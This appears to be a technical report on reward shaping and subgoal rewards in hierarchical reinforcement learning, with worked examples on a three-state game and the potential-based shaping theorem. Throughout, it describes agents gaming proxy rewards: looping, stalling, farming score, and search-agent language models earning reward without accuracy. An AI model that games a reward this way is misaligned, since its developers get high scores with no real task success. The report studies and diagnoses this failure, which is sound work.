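# Shaping rewards for subgoals that drift from winning in hierarchical reinforcement learning

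## Rewards, subgoals and two-level agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Designers use it to build agents that play strategy games, fly simulated aircraft and control robots. In many of these tasks, the outcome that matters, such as winning a match, comes only at the end, and an untrained agent rarely reaches it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as closing the distance to an enemy or moving around to its side. This practice, called reward shaping, can shorten training considerably, but it can also produce an agent that keeps getting better at collecting the added rewards and stops getting better at winning.

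### States, actions and returns

Most of the field's vocabulary appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A state describes the situation completely enough that the earlier history adds nothing useful. An episode is one complete run, such as one match. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every state.

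The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from now on is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and for 0.84 if it needs 17. So discounting puts a mild pressure on the agent to hurry. One can also read a γ of 0.99 as a one per cent chance, at every step, that the game breaks off.

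The value function gives the expected return from each state, assuming that the agent follows a particular policy from there. A winning position therefore has a very low value under a policy that never makes the winning move.

### A small game

A game with three states can show most of what can go wrong. A unit starts in Far and can move to Near, then to Flank, a position on the enemy's side. From Flank it can assault, and in any state it can wait. An assault ends the episode and wins with probability 0.5. The agent receives a reward of +1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a time-out or any other step. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Winning is the outcome the designer wants, so it is called the win condition, and it is the standard for judging every other reward.

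Assaulting from Flank has an expected return of 0.5, and waiting there until time runs out has a return of 0. Waiting one step before assaulting lowers the expected return only slightly, to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. A unit that moves on and assaults has an expected return of 0.495 from Near and 0.490 from Far. The designer does not know these values and has guessed how promising each state is. The guesses are potentials, written Φ(s).

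| State | Designer's potential Φ | Value if the unit goes straight on and assaults |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 0.490 |
| Near | 0.4 | 0.495 |
| Flank | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The guesses rank the states correctly, but they are too high for the flank and give the starting position no value, although a competent unit wins from there half the time. Designers often have only rough guesses like these, because if they knew the true values, they would have little need for learning.

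### Why a reward for winning alone is slow to learn from

A sparse reward is one that arrives only when the agent meets or misses the win condition, usually at the end of an episode. It measures the right thing, but an untrained agent may never receive the reward for winning. Suppose a win takes ten correct decisions in a row, with four options each time. An agent that picks at random then wins about once in a million episodes, and all the other episodes give it the same reward.

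Even after a win, the information spreads slowly. A common learning method, temporal-difference learning, updates its estimate V(s) after each move from state s to state s′ by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a small learning rate. Start the three-state game with every estimate at 0 and η at 0.1. Until the first win, every update is exactly zero. The first successful assault raises the estimate for Flank to 0.1. In the next episode the move from Near to Flank raises the estimate for Near to 0.0099, and only in the episode after that does the estimate for Far move at all, to about 0.001. Other algorithms pass credit back faster by using the result of the whole episode at once, but then they credit every move in a won match, including the bad ones.

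Learning from the win reward alone is difficult, but people sometimes overstate the difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player fighting game in which the baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from the win reward, and the researchers added a reward for damage. But *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in an online strategy game from the win/loss reward alone, with self-play games that average about 730 turns. The same paper reports a controlled comparison of training with and without shaping, with four runs for each reward and one graphics processor per run. After 24 hours, the runs with shaping led by 150 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of about 70 per cent. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 Elo, or about 63 per cent, and the best run without shaping ranked above two of the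 four with it. On this evidence, learning from a sparse reward takes more computing time, and whether a project can use one depends on its computing budget.

### Shaping rewards and subgoal rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to guide learning towards the win condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the addition, while the designer still judges it on R alone. This report is about the difference between what the agent is trained on and what it is judged on.

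A subgoal reward gives the agent extra reward for reaching or holding an intermediate state, for example +0.1 for every step that the unit stands in Flank. Potential-based shaping bases the extra reward on the change in promise from one state to the next. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the first step in the small game, from Far to Near, gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.396. Either kind of reward lets an untrained agent start learning well before its first win.

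In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals. A chess agent, for example, should receive reward for winning the game and none for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and still lose. In their view, the reward should express what the designer wants, and knowledge about how to get it belongs elsewhere in the system. This advice is sound when an agent can learn to play well from a reward for winning alone. The designers of the fighting-game agent could not get good play that way, so they tried to make their extra reward agree with winning. It is a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage received, with a bonus for a win and a penalty for a loss, and they intend the better player to score higher on average. They also offer the weights as a way to control how aggressive the agent is. These two aims can conflict, since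 a change of weights that makes an agent more aggressive need not make it win more often.

### A selector and its sub-policies

Another way to make a long task learnable is to divide it into subtasks. A two-level agent has several sub-policies, each a controller for one subtask, and a selector, a higher-level policy that decides which sub-policy acts. The small game has three sub-policies. *Approach* takes the unit from Far to Near, *flank* takes it from Near to Flank, and *attack* launches the assault. The sub-policies choose the individual moves. The selector chooses a sub-policy, such as *approach*, lets it run, and then chooses again.

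A two-level agent needs a rule for when a sub-policy stops. In the options framework, one of the two main designs that Murphy covers, each sub-policy has its own stopping rule and a set of states in which it may start. Other agents choose again among their sub-policies at fixed intervals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by Pope and colleagues, describes a simulated F-16 pilot whose selector picked among three sub-policies ten times a second. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a thesis on wargaming agents, the sub-policies acted fifty times a second, so each choice covered about five low-level actions.

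The levels can also learn from different rewards. In feudal reinforcement learning, the other main design, a manager gives a worker a subgoal and the worker receives a reward for reaching it. Only the top level receives the reward for the task. In the small game, this design rewards *approach* for reaching Near and *flank* for reaching Flank, whatever happens afterwards. Its advantage is that each sub-policy has a short task with frequent reward, and the selector has to get only a few decisions right in each match.

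Murphy notes that feudal agents are somewhat easier to train but may end up worse than the best single-level policy, because each level learns with respect to a local goal and no level below the top optimises the overall one. For instance, a *flank* controller might arrive quickly but in full view of the enemy. (The small game leaves this out, since every arrival in Flank is equally good there.) Two-level agents can still be a good choice. Pope and colleagues found that, against every individual opponent in their evaluation, the selector won at least as often as the best of its sub-policies did alone, and against many opponents it did significantly better.

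### Measuring drift and stall

Drift and stall describe the failure that concerns designers most, and both can be measured. Drift occurs when the shaped return, R + F, keeps rising during training but the win rate does not. Designers can detect it by recording the shaped return throughout training, measuring the win rate in a set of matches at the same checkpoints, and plotting the two curves together. A stall happens within an episode, when the agent stays in or circles around a rewarded intermediate state and does not go on to win. A stalling agent has a high shaped return and a low win rate, and counting time-outs by final state will confirm the diagnosis.

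In an invented example, the designer of the small game gives a reward of +1 for the first arrival in Flank, with no discounting. Early in training, the unit reaches Flank in 20 per cent of episodes and always assaults from there. It wins 10 per cent of its matches, so its average return is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 per episode. Later it reaches Flank in 90 per cent of episodes but assaults in only a tenth of those. The average return has more than tripled, to 0.945, while the win rate has fallen to 4.5 per cent. Someone who watched only the average return would conclude that training was going well.

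Interpreting the win-rate curve requires knowing the highest win rate possible. No policy in the small game wins more than half its matches, so a flat line at 50 per cent means the agent has nothing left to learn about winning, while a flat line at 5 per cent means something is wrong. Drift and stall can also occur separately. An agent that reaches the flank ever faster and then attacks badly is drifting without stalling. An agent whose curves have both gone flat may stall in every match even after it has stopped drifting.

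The aim of NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, is to "ascend" at the end of a very long quest. Agents almost never manage this, so developers commonly train them on the game's score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that many high-scoring agents at the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge stalled in the early levels, killing monsters over and over instead of going deeper.

The score in that case was a proxy reward, meaning any reward that stands in for the win condition and can diverge from it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a small measured example. An agent learned for 500 episodes from a shaped proxy reward for cleaning, and its true reward stayed close to zero throughout. In a run of its final policy, it collected 23 points of proxy reward and no true reward. A second agent, trained under a constraint meant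 to remove the exploit, collected the same 23 proxy points and 2 of the 4 available points of true reward. It also trained for longer, 800 episodes, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the constraint's effect. But it shows that two agents with identical proxy returns can differ in whether they do the task at all.

For the same reason, one cannot rank reward designs by the return each produces. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward designs for language models that answer questions by searching. In one set of runs, the design that gave partial credit for near-misses and a further 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest rate of exactly correct answers, 20.5 per cent. The design that rewarded only exact answers reached a reward of 0.216 and a rate of 21.6 per cent. The accuracy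 gap of about one point is small enough to be noise, but the much higher reward came with no gain in accuracy.

Published comparisons do not always account for this. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* describes a study of air combat between drones in which a two-level agent, with attack, retreat and defend as its top-level options, earned a reward of about 950, against 650 for a single-level agent. The study reported no match scores, so it is unknown whether the agent with the higher reward also won more fights. Bahrpeyma recommends evaluating agents on the task reward throughout training and reporting the shaped return separately, which is what one needs to see drift.

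Agents that learn from subgoal rewards often fail to win, even though, by a well-known theorem, potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best. If the best policy in the small game is to advance and assault, it remains the best after the designer adds rewards built from the potentials 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The next three sections explain what the theorem guarantees, which coding choices break its conditions, and how a correct shaping reward can still slow learning. The sections after them cover subgoal rewards that are not potential-based, the faults that appear when sub-policies learn from separate rewards, and the record in games, air combat, robots and coding agents.

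## The potential-based rule and what it guarantees

The theorem answers a puzzle from the 1990s, when agents collected their designers' extra rewards and neglected the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded driving towards the goal and did not penalise driving away from it. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, quotes their diagnosis: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function." A rider on a circle heads towards a distant goal about half the time, so the reward function paid for half of each lap and charged nothing for the other half. (Later accounts sometimes describe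 small circles near the goal. The original ones were wide and went around the starting point.)

In a similar failure, a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell the case in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, citing *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that contains the theorem. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to a single cause, extra rewards that did not come from a potential function.

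### A loop that pays better than winning

The small game has the same weakness once the unit can retreat from Near to Far, a move it has not needed until now. Suppose the designer pays 0.4 for each move from Far to Near and charges nothing for the way back. A unit that shuttles between the two states collects 0.4 on every second step. With γ = 0.99, an endless shuttle is worth

0.4 + 0.99² × 0.4 + 0.99⁴ × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 20.1

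An assault from Flank is worth 0.5. Limiting each match to 100 steps would reduce the value of the shuttle to about 12.7, still far more than the unit can earn by fighting. There is also no good time to stop shuttling, because each extra lap earns 0.4 and the two-step delay reduces the value of advancing by less than 0.02.

Raising the reward for winning does not reliably help. In an example from Klassen's lecture, each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 1 instead of -2, so repeating them enough times yields more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

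*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives a general formula for the reward an agent collects from such a loop. Over any closed loop, the rises in potential equal the drops, so a bonus that rewards rises and ignores drops adds up to half the total movement in potential per loop. The paper also tests the effect on an agent that had 324 steps to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a wall or, in another task, in a strip of lava. One version of the reward gave a bonus for every step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Another used the same distance as a potential.

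On the wall task, all ten runs without shaping learned to reach the goal, as did all ten with the potential-based version. With the one-sided bonus, none of the ten runs on the wall task or the ten on the lava task did. These agents looped in almost every episode, and episodes that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 with the potential-based version. The tasks are small and only one learning algorithm was tested, but the comparison is clean because both versions contain the same information about where the goal is.

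### The theorem and its derivation

Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can choose any function Φ of the state, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to every move from s to s′, and leave the set of best policies exactly as it was. Every policy that is best with the added reward is best without it, and the other way round.

The proof needs little more than addition. Let an agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

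[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the next one contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, and forgetting to do so is one of the coding errors in the next section. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so nothing the agent does afterwards can change it.

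Course notes from MIT (2022) explain informally that the agent receives a credit for a state's potential when it enters the state and loses that credit on the next step. They also give a test case, a task with no reward of its own, in which every policy is equally good both before and after potential-based shaping.

The result covers all policies, including bad ones. If V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s, its expected return with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every policy, so the difference between any two policies' expected returns from s doesn't change. As Klassen points out, a policy that is close to the best under the shaped reward is therefore equally close under the original one. This matters in practice because few agents reach the best policy.

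The same subtraction applies to the values of single actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, shaping does not change the ranking of the actions.

In the small game, the designer's potentials of 0 for Far, 0.4 for Near and 0.7 for Flank remove the gain from shuttling. Moving from Far to Near still earns 0.396, but retreating now earns −0.4, which is −0.396 after discounting by one step, so the lap earns zero in total. The following table gives the value of three policies from the start of the match under each reward.

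| Policy, starting in Far | Win reward only | With 0.4 for each move from Far to Near | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance and assault | 0.490 | 0.890 | 0.490 |
| Advance to Flank and wait for ever | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shuttle between Far and Near for ever | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |

The last column repeats the win-reward column because Far has a potential of 0. Shaping does change the values from Flank. Each step of waiting there earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.007, which adds up to −0.7 over an endless wait. An assault ends the episode, so its shaping reward is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, and adding the expected 0.5 for winning gives −0.2. Shaping lowers both values by 0.7, so assaulting is still better by 0.5.

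A loop may therefore contain moves with positive rewards and still be harmless. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. With negative potentials, a lap can earn slightly more than zero, but the shaping rewards from endless laps then add up to −Φ(s₀), the same total that every other policy gets from that starting state.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential need not be accurate either. Suppose the designer of the small game gets the order backwards and gives Far a potential of 0.7, Near 0.4 and Flank 0. From the start, advancing and assaulting is then worth −0.21 and waiting in Far is worth −0.7, so advancing is still better by 0.49. But the immediate rewards favor waiting, since the first step forward gives about −0.3 and a step of waiting gives −0.007.

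Two extensions of the theorem matter for games. The first is to players who see only part of the map, as is often the case. Ng and colleagues stated the theorem for agents that observe the full state, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the cancellation happens along every trajectory, whatever the agent could see. The guarantee therefore also holds for an agent with a limited view, apart from a small remainder when a match runs out of time. The second extension is to matches between several learning agents, where the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Bahrpeyma cites Devlin and Kudenko, who showed that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone.

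Designers can also use the cancellation to check their code. If they are shaping the win reward, the average discounted return with shaping equals the average discounted win reward minus a constant. The two should rise and fall together, so pronounced drift between them suggests a mistake in the shaping. Faster wins can raise both slightly without changing the win rate. The check does not work on an undiscounted sum of rewards, because the potentials cancel only partly.

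### What the converse does and does not imply

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. A designer can multiply the whole reward by a positive number or add a potential-based term without changing the best policy, but any other change may alter it unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A bonus that cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) will lead an agent to the wrong choice in some task. If a bonus has the same discounted total along every route from a state s to the end of the episode, and this holds for every s, then defining Φ(s) as minus that total makes the bonus equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So a bonus without this form must have a larger total along one route than along another from the same state, say by an amount d. We can then construct a task in which the route with the smaller bonus has the higher true return, by half of d. An agent that maximises the shaped reward will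 take the other route, which is worse.

The invented task may look nothing like the designer's own. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), there is *an* environment that exploits a non-potential bonus. People sometimes take this to mean that every such bonus does harm in every game. Bahrpeyma objects to that reading, and the small game is a counterexample. In its original form the unit could not retreat, so it could collect the 0.4 for reaching Near only once, and advancing to assault remained the best policy. The bonus became harmful when the game allowed the unit to retreat.

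Even when the unit can retreat, a small enough bonus is safe. With a bonus of 0.005 per move from Far to Near, shuttling between them forever is worth about 0.25, while advancing to assault is worth 0.495. But with the same bonus and a tougher enemy, against which an assault succeeds only one time in five, advancing is worth 0.201, less than shuttling. To be sure a bonus is safe, the designer would have to know which loops the game allows and how much trying to win is worth, and designers often know neither.

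For a particular task, then, the safe rewards include more than the potential-based ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the task's best policies. Forbes and colleagues propose a different method, Generalized Reward Matching, which gives the agent a bonus of almost any kind and subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends, so the total bonus is zero on every route. The bonus at each step must not depend on later actions. In two small test environments, the method kept the agent from settling on a poor policy that the uncorrected bonus had made attractive.

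### How to build a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Ng and colleagues suggested choosing a potential close to each state's value under the best policy. If the potential equals that value, the best shaped value of every state is zero. In the small game, the potentials would be 0.490, 0.495 and 0.5. Moving from Far to Near then earns zero, and waiting in Far earns about −0.005. The agent could play perfectly by considering only the next reward.

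Nobody has those values at the outset, so the designer estimates them. Ng and colleagues gave recipes for two common kinds of knowledge, and Klassen's lecture sets both out. The distance-based recipe comes from a grid world in which the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that heads for the goal can expect to gain about 0.8 squares per step. The remaining cost is therefore roughly the distance divided by 0.8, and the potential is

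Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. The same recipe would have suited the bicycle. With minus the distance to the goal as its potential, riding away would have cost about as much as riding back earned.

The subgoal-based recipe comes from a grid in which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. That makes five legs. If t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, and n is the number of flags picked up so far, the potential is

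Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The 0.5 places the agent halfway along its current leg, which is about right on average. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag, so the agent earns a reward of 20 for picking up a flag. It cannot earn that reward again by standing on the square where the flag was, because the count n does not change. A potential has to be a function of the state, so the state must include n, and Ng and colleagues enlarged it to keep track of the flags.

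A potential for the soccer robot could be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Touching the ball then earns 0.99, and losing contact a step later earns −1, which is −0.99 after discounting. The two cancel, so vibrating would have earned nothing. Contact with the ball may not be a good estimate of the chance of scoring, and a better potential would probably include where the ball is.

Ng and colleagues reported that such potentials substantially reduced learning time. In the grid experiments they also tried half the estimated distance penalty, and in the flag experiments they tried a more finely tuned estimate.

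### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the rule has a simpler description for agents that keep a table of Q-values. The paper compares an agent that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives only the original reward but starts with each Q-value Φ(s) higher than the first agent's. If both go through the same sequence of moves, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

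In the small game, the shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0, and the other learner starts with its estimates set to the potentials. The learning rate is 0.1, and in the first episode the unit advances, assaults and loses. On the move from Far to Near, the shaped learner's error is 0.396 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0.396, and the other learner's is 0 + 0.99 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.396. The errors are equal because the potential of Near enters the first through the reward and the second through the initial estimate.

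| Move | Shaped learner's estimate, before and after | Other learner's estimate, before and after | Change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to Near | 0 → 0.0396 | 0 → 0.0396 | +0.0396 |
| Near to Flank | 0 → 0.0293 | 0.4 → 0.4293 | +0.0293 |
| Assault, lost | 0 → −0.07 | 0.7 → 0.63 | −0.07 |

An agent that learned from the win reward alone, with every estimate at 0, would have changed nothing in this episode.

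Although the two agents make equal updates, their Q-tables still differ by Φ(s). Wiewiora also shows that the agents choose each action with the same probability if they choose by the differences between the Q-values in a state. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in the state leaves those differences unchanged. This covers the usual methods, such as always taking the action with the highest value, or taking it most of the time and otherwise acting at random.

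The equivalence helps explain the theorem. A potential acts as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value, which experience gradually replaces. In the table above, one lost assault lowered the estimate for Flank from 0.7 to 0.63. By contrast, the agent receives the full 0.4 reward every time it moves to Near, so experience never removes its effect.

Wiewiora concluded that where the states are discrete, designers should set the starting values instead of changing the reward. This is sensible for a game with three states, but most agents for strategy games and air combat use neural networks, which have no table of values to initialize. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence between shaping and setting starting values does not automatically hold for such networks or for every learning rule. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it also fails when potentials change over time, although potential-based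 shaping can still preserve the best policy.

### The limits of the promise

The theorem compares policies and doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds a good one. Wiewiora notes that when an agent's initial Q-values are too low, the time it needs to reach a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they are too high, the growth is only polynomial in a deterministic environment. A potential has the same effects as initial Q-values, so a badly chosen one can make training slower than no shaping at all. The Brown slides call the damage "limited" because the best policy remains the same, but this is reassuring only if training can continue until the agent finds that policy. A later section explains how valid potentials slow learning.

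The guarantee also applies only to the original reward. Shaping preserves the best way to earn that reward, whether it is for winning the match or for a proxy such as the score in NetHack. Likewise, if a designer adds a correct potential to the *flank* sub-policy's own reward, shaping preserves the best way of getting to the flank, whether or not that way helps to win the match.

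## Coding choices that break the guarantee

A shaping reward that differs from γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) by one small term can change which policy is best. In the small game, with potentials of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the correct formula makes assaulting from Flank worth −0.2 and waiting there forever worth −0.7, so the unit should assault. Several easily made coding mistakes make waiting worth more than assaulting.

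### Leaving out the discount factor

With γ at 0.99, a designer may see no harm in rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). One published air-combat reward, discussed later, has this form. But the plain difference contains an extra term:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the correct shaping reward. The rest is an extra reward on every step, proportional to the potential of the state where the unit ends up. In Flank it is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, which exactly cancels the penalty that correct shaping gives for waiting there. Waiting forever is therefore worth 0, while an assault is still worth −0.2. From the start of the match, advancing and then waiting is worth 0.697 and advancing and then assaulting is worth 0.501, so the best policy under this reward never wins.

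The slip is harmless if the potentials are low enough. An assault that wins with probability p has a shaped value of p − Φ(Flank), so the unit stalls only when the potential is higher than the real chance of winning. With a potential of 0.45, it would still assault. A team could therefore use the plain difference for months without trouble and then see its agent begin to stall against a stronger opponent, because p has fallen below the potential.

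If matches have a step limit, the potential is correctly zero at the time-out, and the unit can see the clock, its best plan is to wait in Flank until the last step and then assault. Discounting shrinks the −0.2 the longer the unit delays the assault. The unit wins as often as before, but every match runs to the limit.

The repair is to restore the discount factor, and *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) specifies the one in the learner's own update rule. (A learner that does not discount at all can use the plain difference.) In a two-level agent, the factor must also match the length of the selector's choice. If a choice runs for k steps and the learner discounts each of them, the shaping reward for the whole stretch is γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the selector can order the unit to wait five steps at a time, and the designer multiplies by 0.99 instead of 0.99⁵.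 Each order to wait is then penalised by 0.007 instead of 0.034, and waiting forever is worth about −0.14, which is again better than the assault.

Adding up the discounted shaping rewards from a single finished match will catch most of these mistakes. The total should be −Φ(s₀), which is zero for a match that starts in Far. With the plain difference, advancing and assaulting gives 0.011 instead. The test works equally well on reward code written by a language model.

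### Leaving a potential in place at a time-out

Many matches end because time runs out, and the unit may then be in a state with a high potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that when the potentials cancel over an episode of N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over. This term depends on where the episode stops, and so on what the agent did. Even a state in the middle of the map counts as a final state if time runs out there.

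If the designer leaves the potential at 0.7, a unit in Flank with T steps left gets a return of −0.7(1 − 0.99ᵀ) by waiting until the time-out.

| Steps left | Waiting until the time-out | Assaulting now |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | −0.439 | −0.2 |
| 34 | −0.203 | −0.2 |
| 33 | −0.198 | −0.2 |
| 10 | −0.067 | −0.2 |

Waiting is better than assaulting when 33 or fewer steps remain. In a 100-step match, a unit that heads straight for Flank arrives with 98 steps left and should still assault, so the fault would show up only in units that arrive late. In a match of 35 steps or fewer, stalling is the best policy from the start. Waiting is better whenever γᵀΦ(Flank) is greater than p, where T is the number of steps left. Against an enemy who loses only one assault in five, the limit rises from 33 steps to 124. With the original enemy and γ at 0.999, it is 336. Designers of long games tend to choose a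 γ close to 1, which makes the fault worse.

Grześ's example has two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ also shows that the fault can create a new Nash equilibrium. In one outcome of a two-player coordination game, the players lose 10 points. Sensible players would not normally settle on that outcome, but they will if its final state has a large enough potential.

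Setting the potential to zero at the last state of every episode, including episodes that run out of time, fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential in matches that continue past it. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but he now points out that this fails. Suppose a frontal assault from Near won 60 per cent of the time, making it worth 0.6, against 0.495 for going round to the flank. If the designer drops the last shaping reward, the flanking route also earns 0.293 for the move to Flank, and no later reward cancels it. That route is then worth 0.788, so the agent takes it even though it is worse.

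Setting the potential to zero is right when the learner treats the time-out as the end of the game. Some learners instead treat it as an interruption and add their own estimate of the last state's value. That estimate already has Φ subtracted from it, so the designer should leave the potential in place.

A constant reward on every step causes the same problem. A bonus of 0.01 per step for staying alive is equivalent to a potential of −1 in every state, including final states, where the potential should be zero. With this bonus and no other shaping, waiting forever in the small game is worth 1 and an assault is worth 0.51.

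Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that when the potential is set to zero at the end of an episode, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. A unit that reaches Flank and times out does no better than one that never left Far. If the potential stayed at 0.7, a 100-step match that ended in Flank would return 0.256 and one spent in Far would return 0, a difference that is useful to an agent that has never won. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the biased reward and train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the biased reward and chooses the actions during training. The other learns from the true reward and supplies the final policy. They prove that this second learner converges to the best policy, provided that the learning method can learn from actions another policy chose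 and that exploration never rules out any action.

### Bonuses for the first visit only

Designers often give a subgoal bonus only once per match so that the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. This prevents endless loops, but the bonus is still not potential-based. Suppose a bonus B is added for the first arrival in Flank, in the version of the game where a frontal assault from Near wins 60 per cent of the time. Going round the flank is now worth B + 0.495 from Near, so any bonus above 0.105 makes the unit take the worse route. Its win rate drops from 60 to 50 per cent, even though it never loops or stalls. When every route to victory passes through the subgoal, as in the original game, the bonus does not change the best policy.

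The unit's position also does not show whether it has already collected the bonus. Suppose the designer rewards only the first move from Far to Near, and the unit can retreat. A learner that sees only positions keeps one estimate for that move, averaged over first and later arrivals. If most of the arrivals it has experienced are first arrivals, the learner will see going back to Far as attractive, although a second trip earns nothing. The estimate falls after enough fruitless trips and can rise again when the unit stops making them.

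Both problems can be fixed by recording the visit in the state and defining the potential on the enlarged state. Ng, Harada and Russell handled the numbered flags this way. The potential might be 0.4 from the unit's first arrival in Near onwards, wherever it goes next, and zero when the match ends. Bahrpeyma notes that potentials indexed by the current step of a plan work the same way. They are fixed functions of a larger state, so the original theorem covers them even though they appear to change as the plan advances.

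Another approach keeps the one-time bonuses and takes them back after a win. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, used it for agents that follow instructions in BabyAI, a grid world with simple commands. An agent told to put a red ball next to a green key gets a bonus λ the first time it completes a relevant smaller task, such as going to the red ball. If it then completes the whole instruction at step N, its final reward is

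r_N − Σ γᵗ⁻ᴺλ

where the sum runs over the steps t at which it received a bonus. The negative exponent makes each deduction slightly larger than the bonus, to make up for the delay. In the small game, bonuses of 0.1 for reaching Near and Flank would lead to a deduction of 0.203 from the reward for a win on the third move. After discounting, that equals the two bonuses exactly.

Failed runs keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues considered taking these back too, and decided against it because every failed run would then have a return of zero and the encouragement to explore might be lost. Instead they limit the size of the bonus. If H is the step limit, r_H the reward for succeeding at the last moment and n the number of possible subtasks, they require

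λ < γᴴr_H / n

so that no failed run can score higher than a run of the best policy. The argument takes for granted that the best policy always succeeds. In a game of chance it may not. With a 35-step limit and two subgoals, the bound in the small game is about 0.35, so a bonus of 0.3 would pass. When the frontal assault wins 60 per cent of the time, that route is worth 0.594 plus 0.3 in the 40 per cent of matches it loses, or 0.714 in all. The flanking route is worth 0.490 plus 0.597 in the half it loses, or 0.789. The agent goes round the flank because losing from there leaves it with more bonuses.

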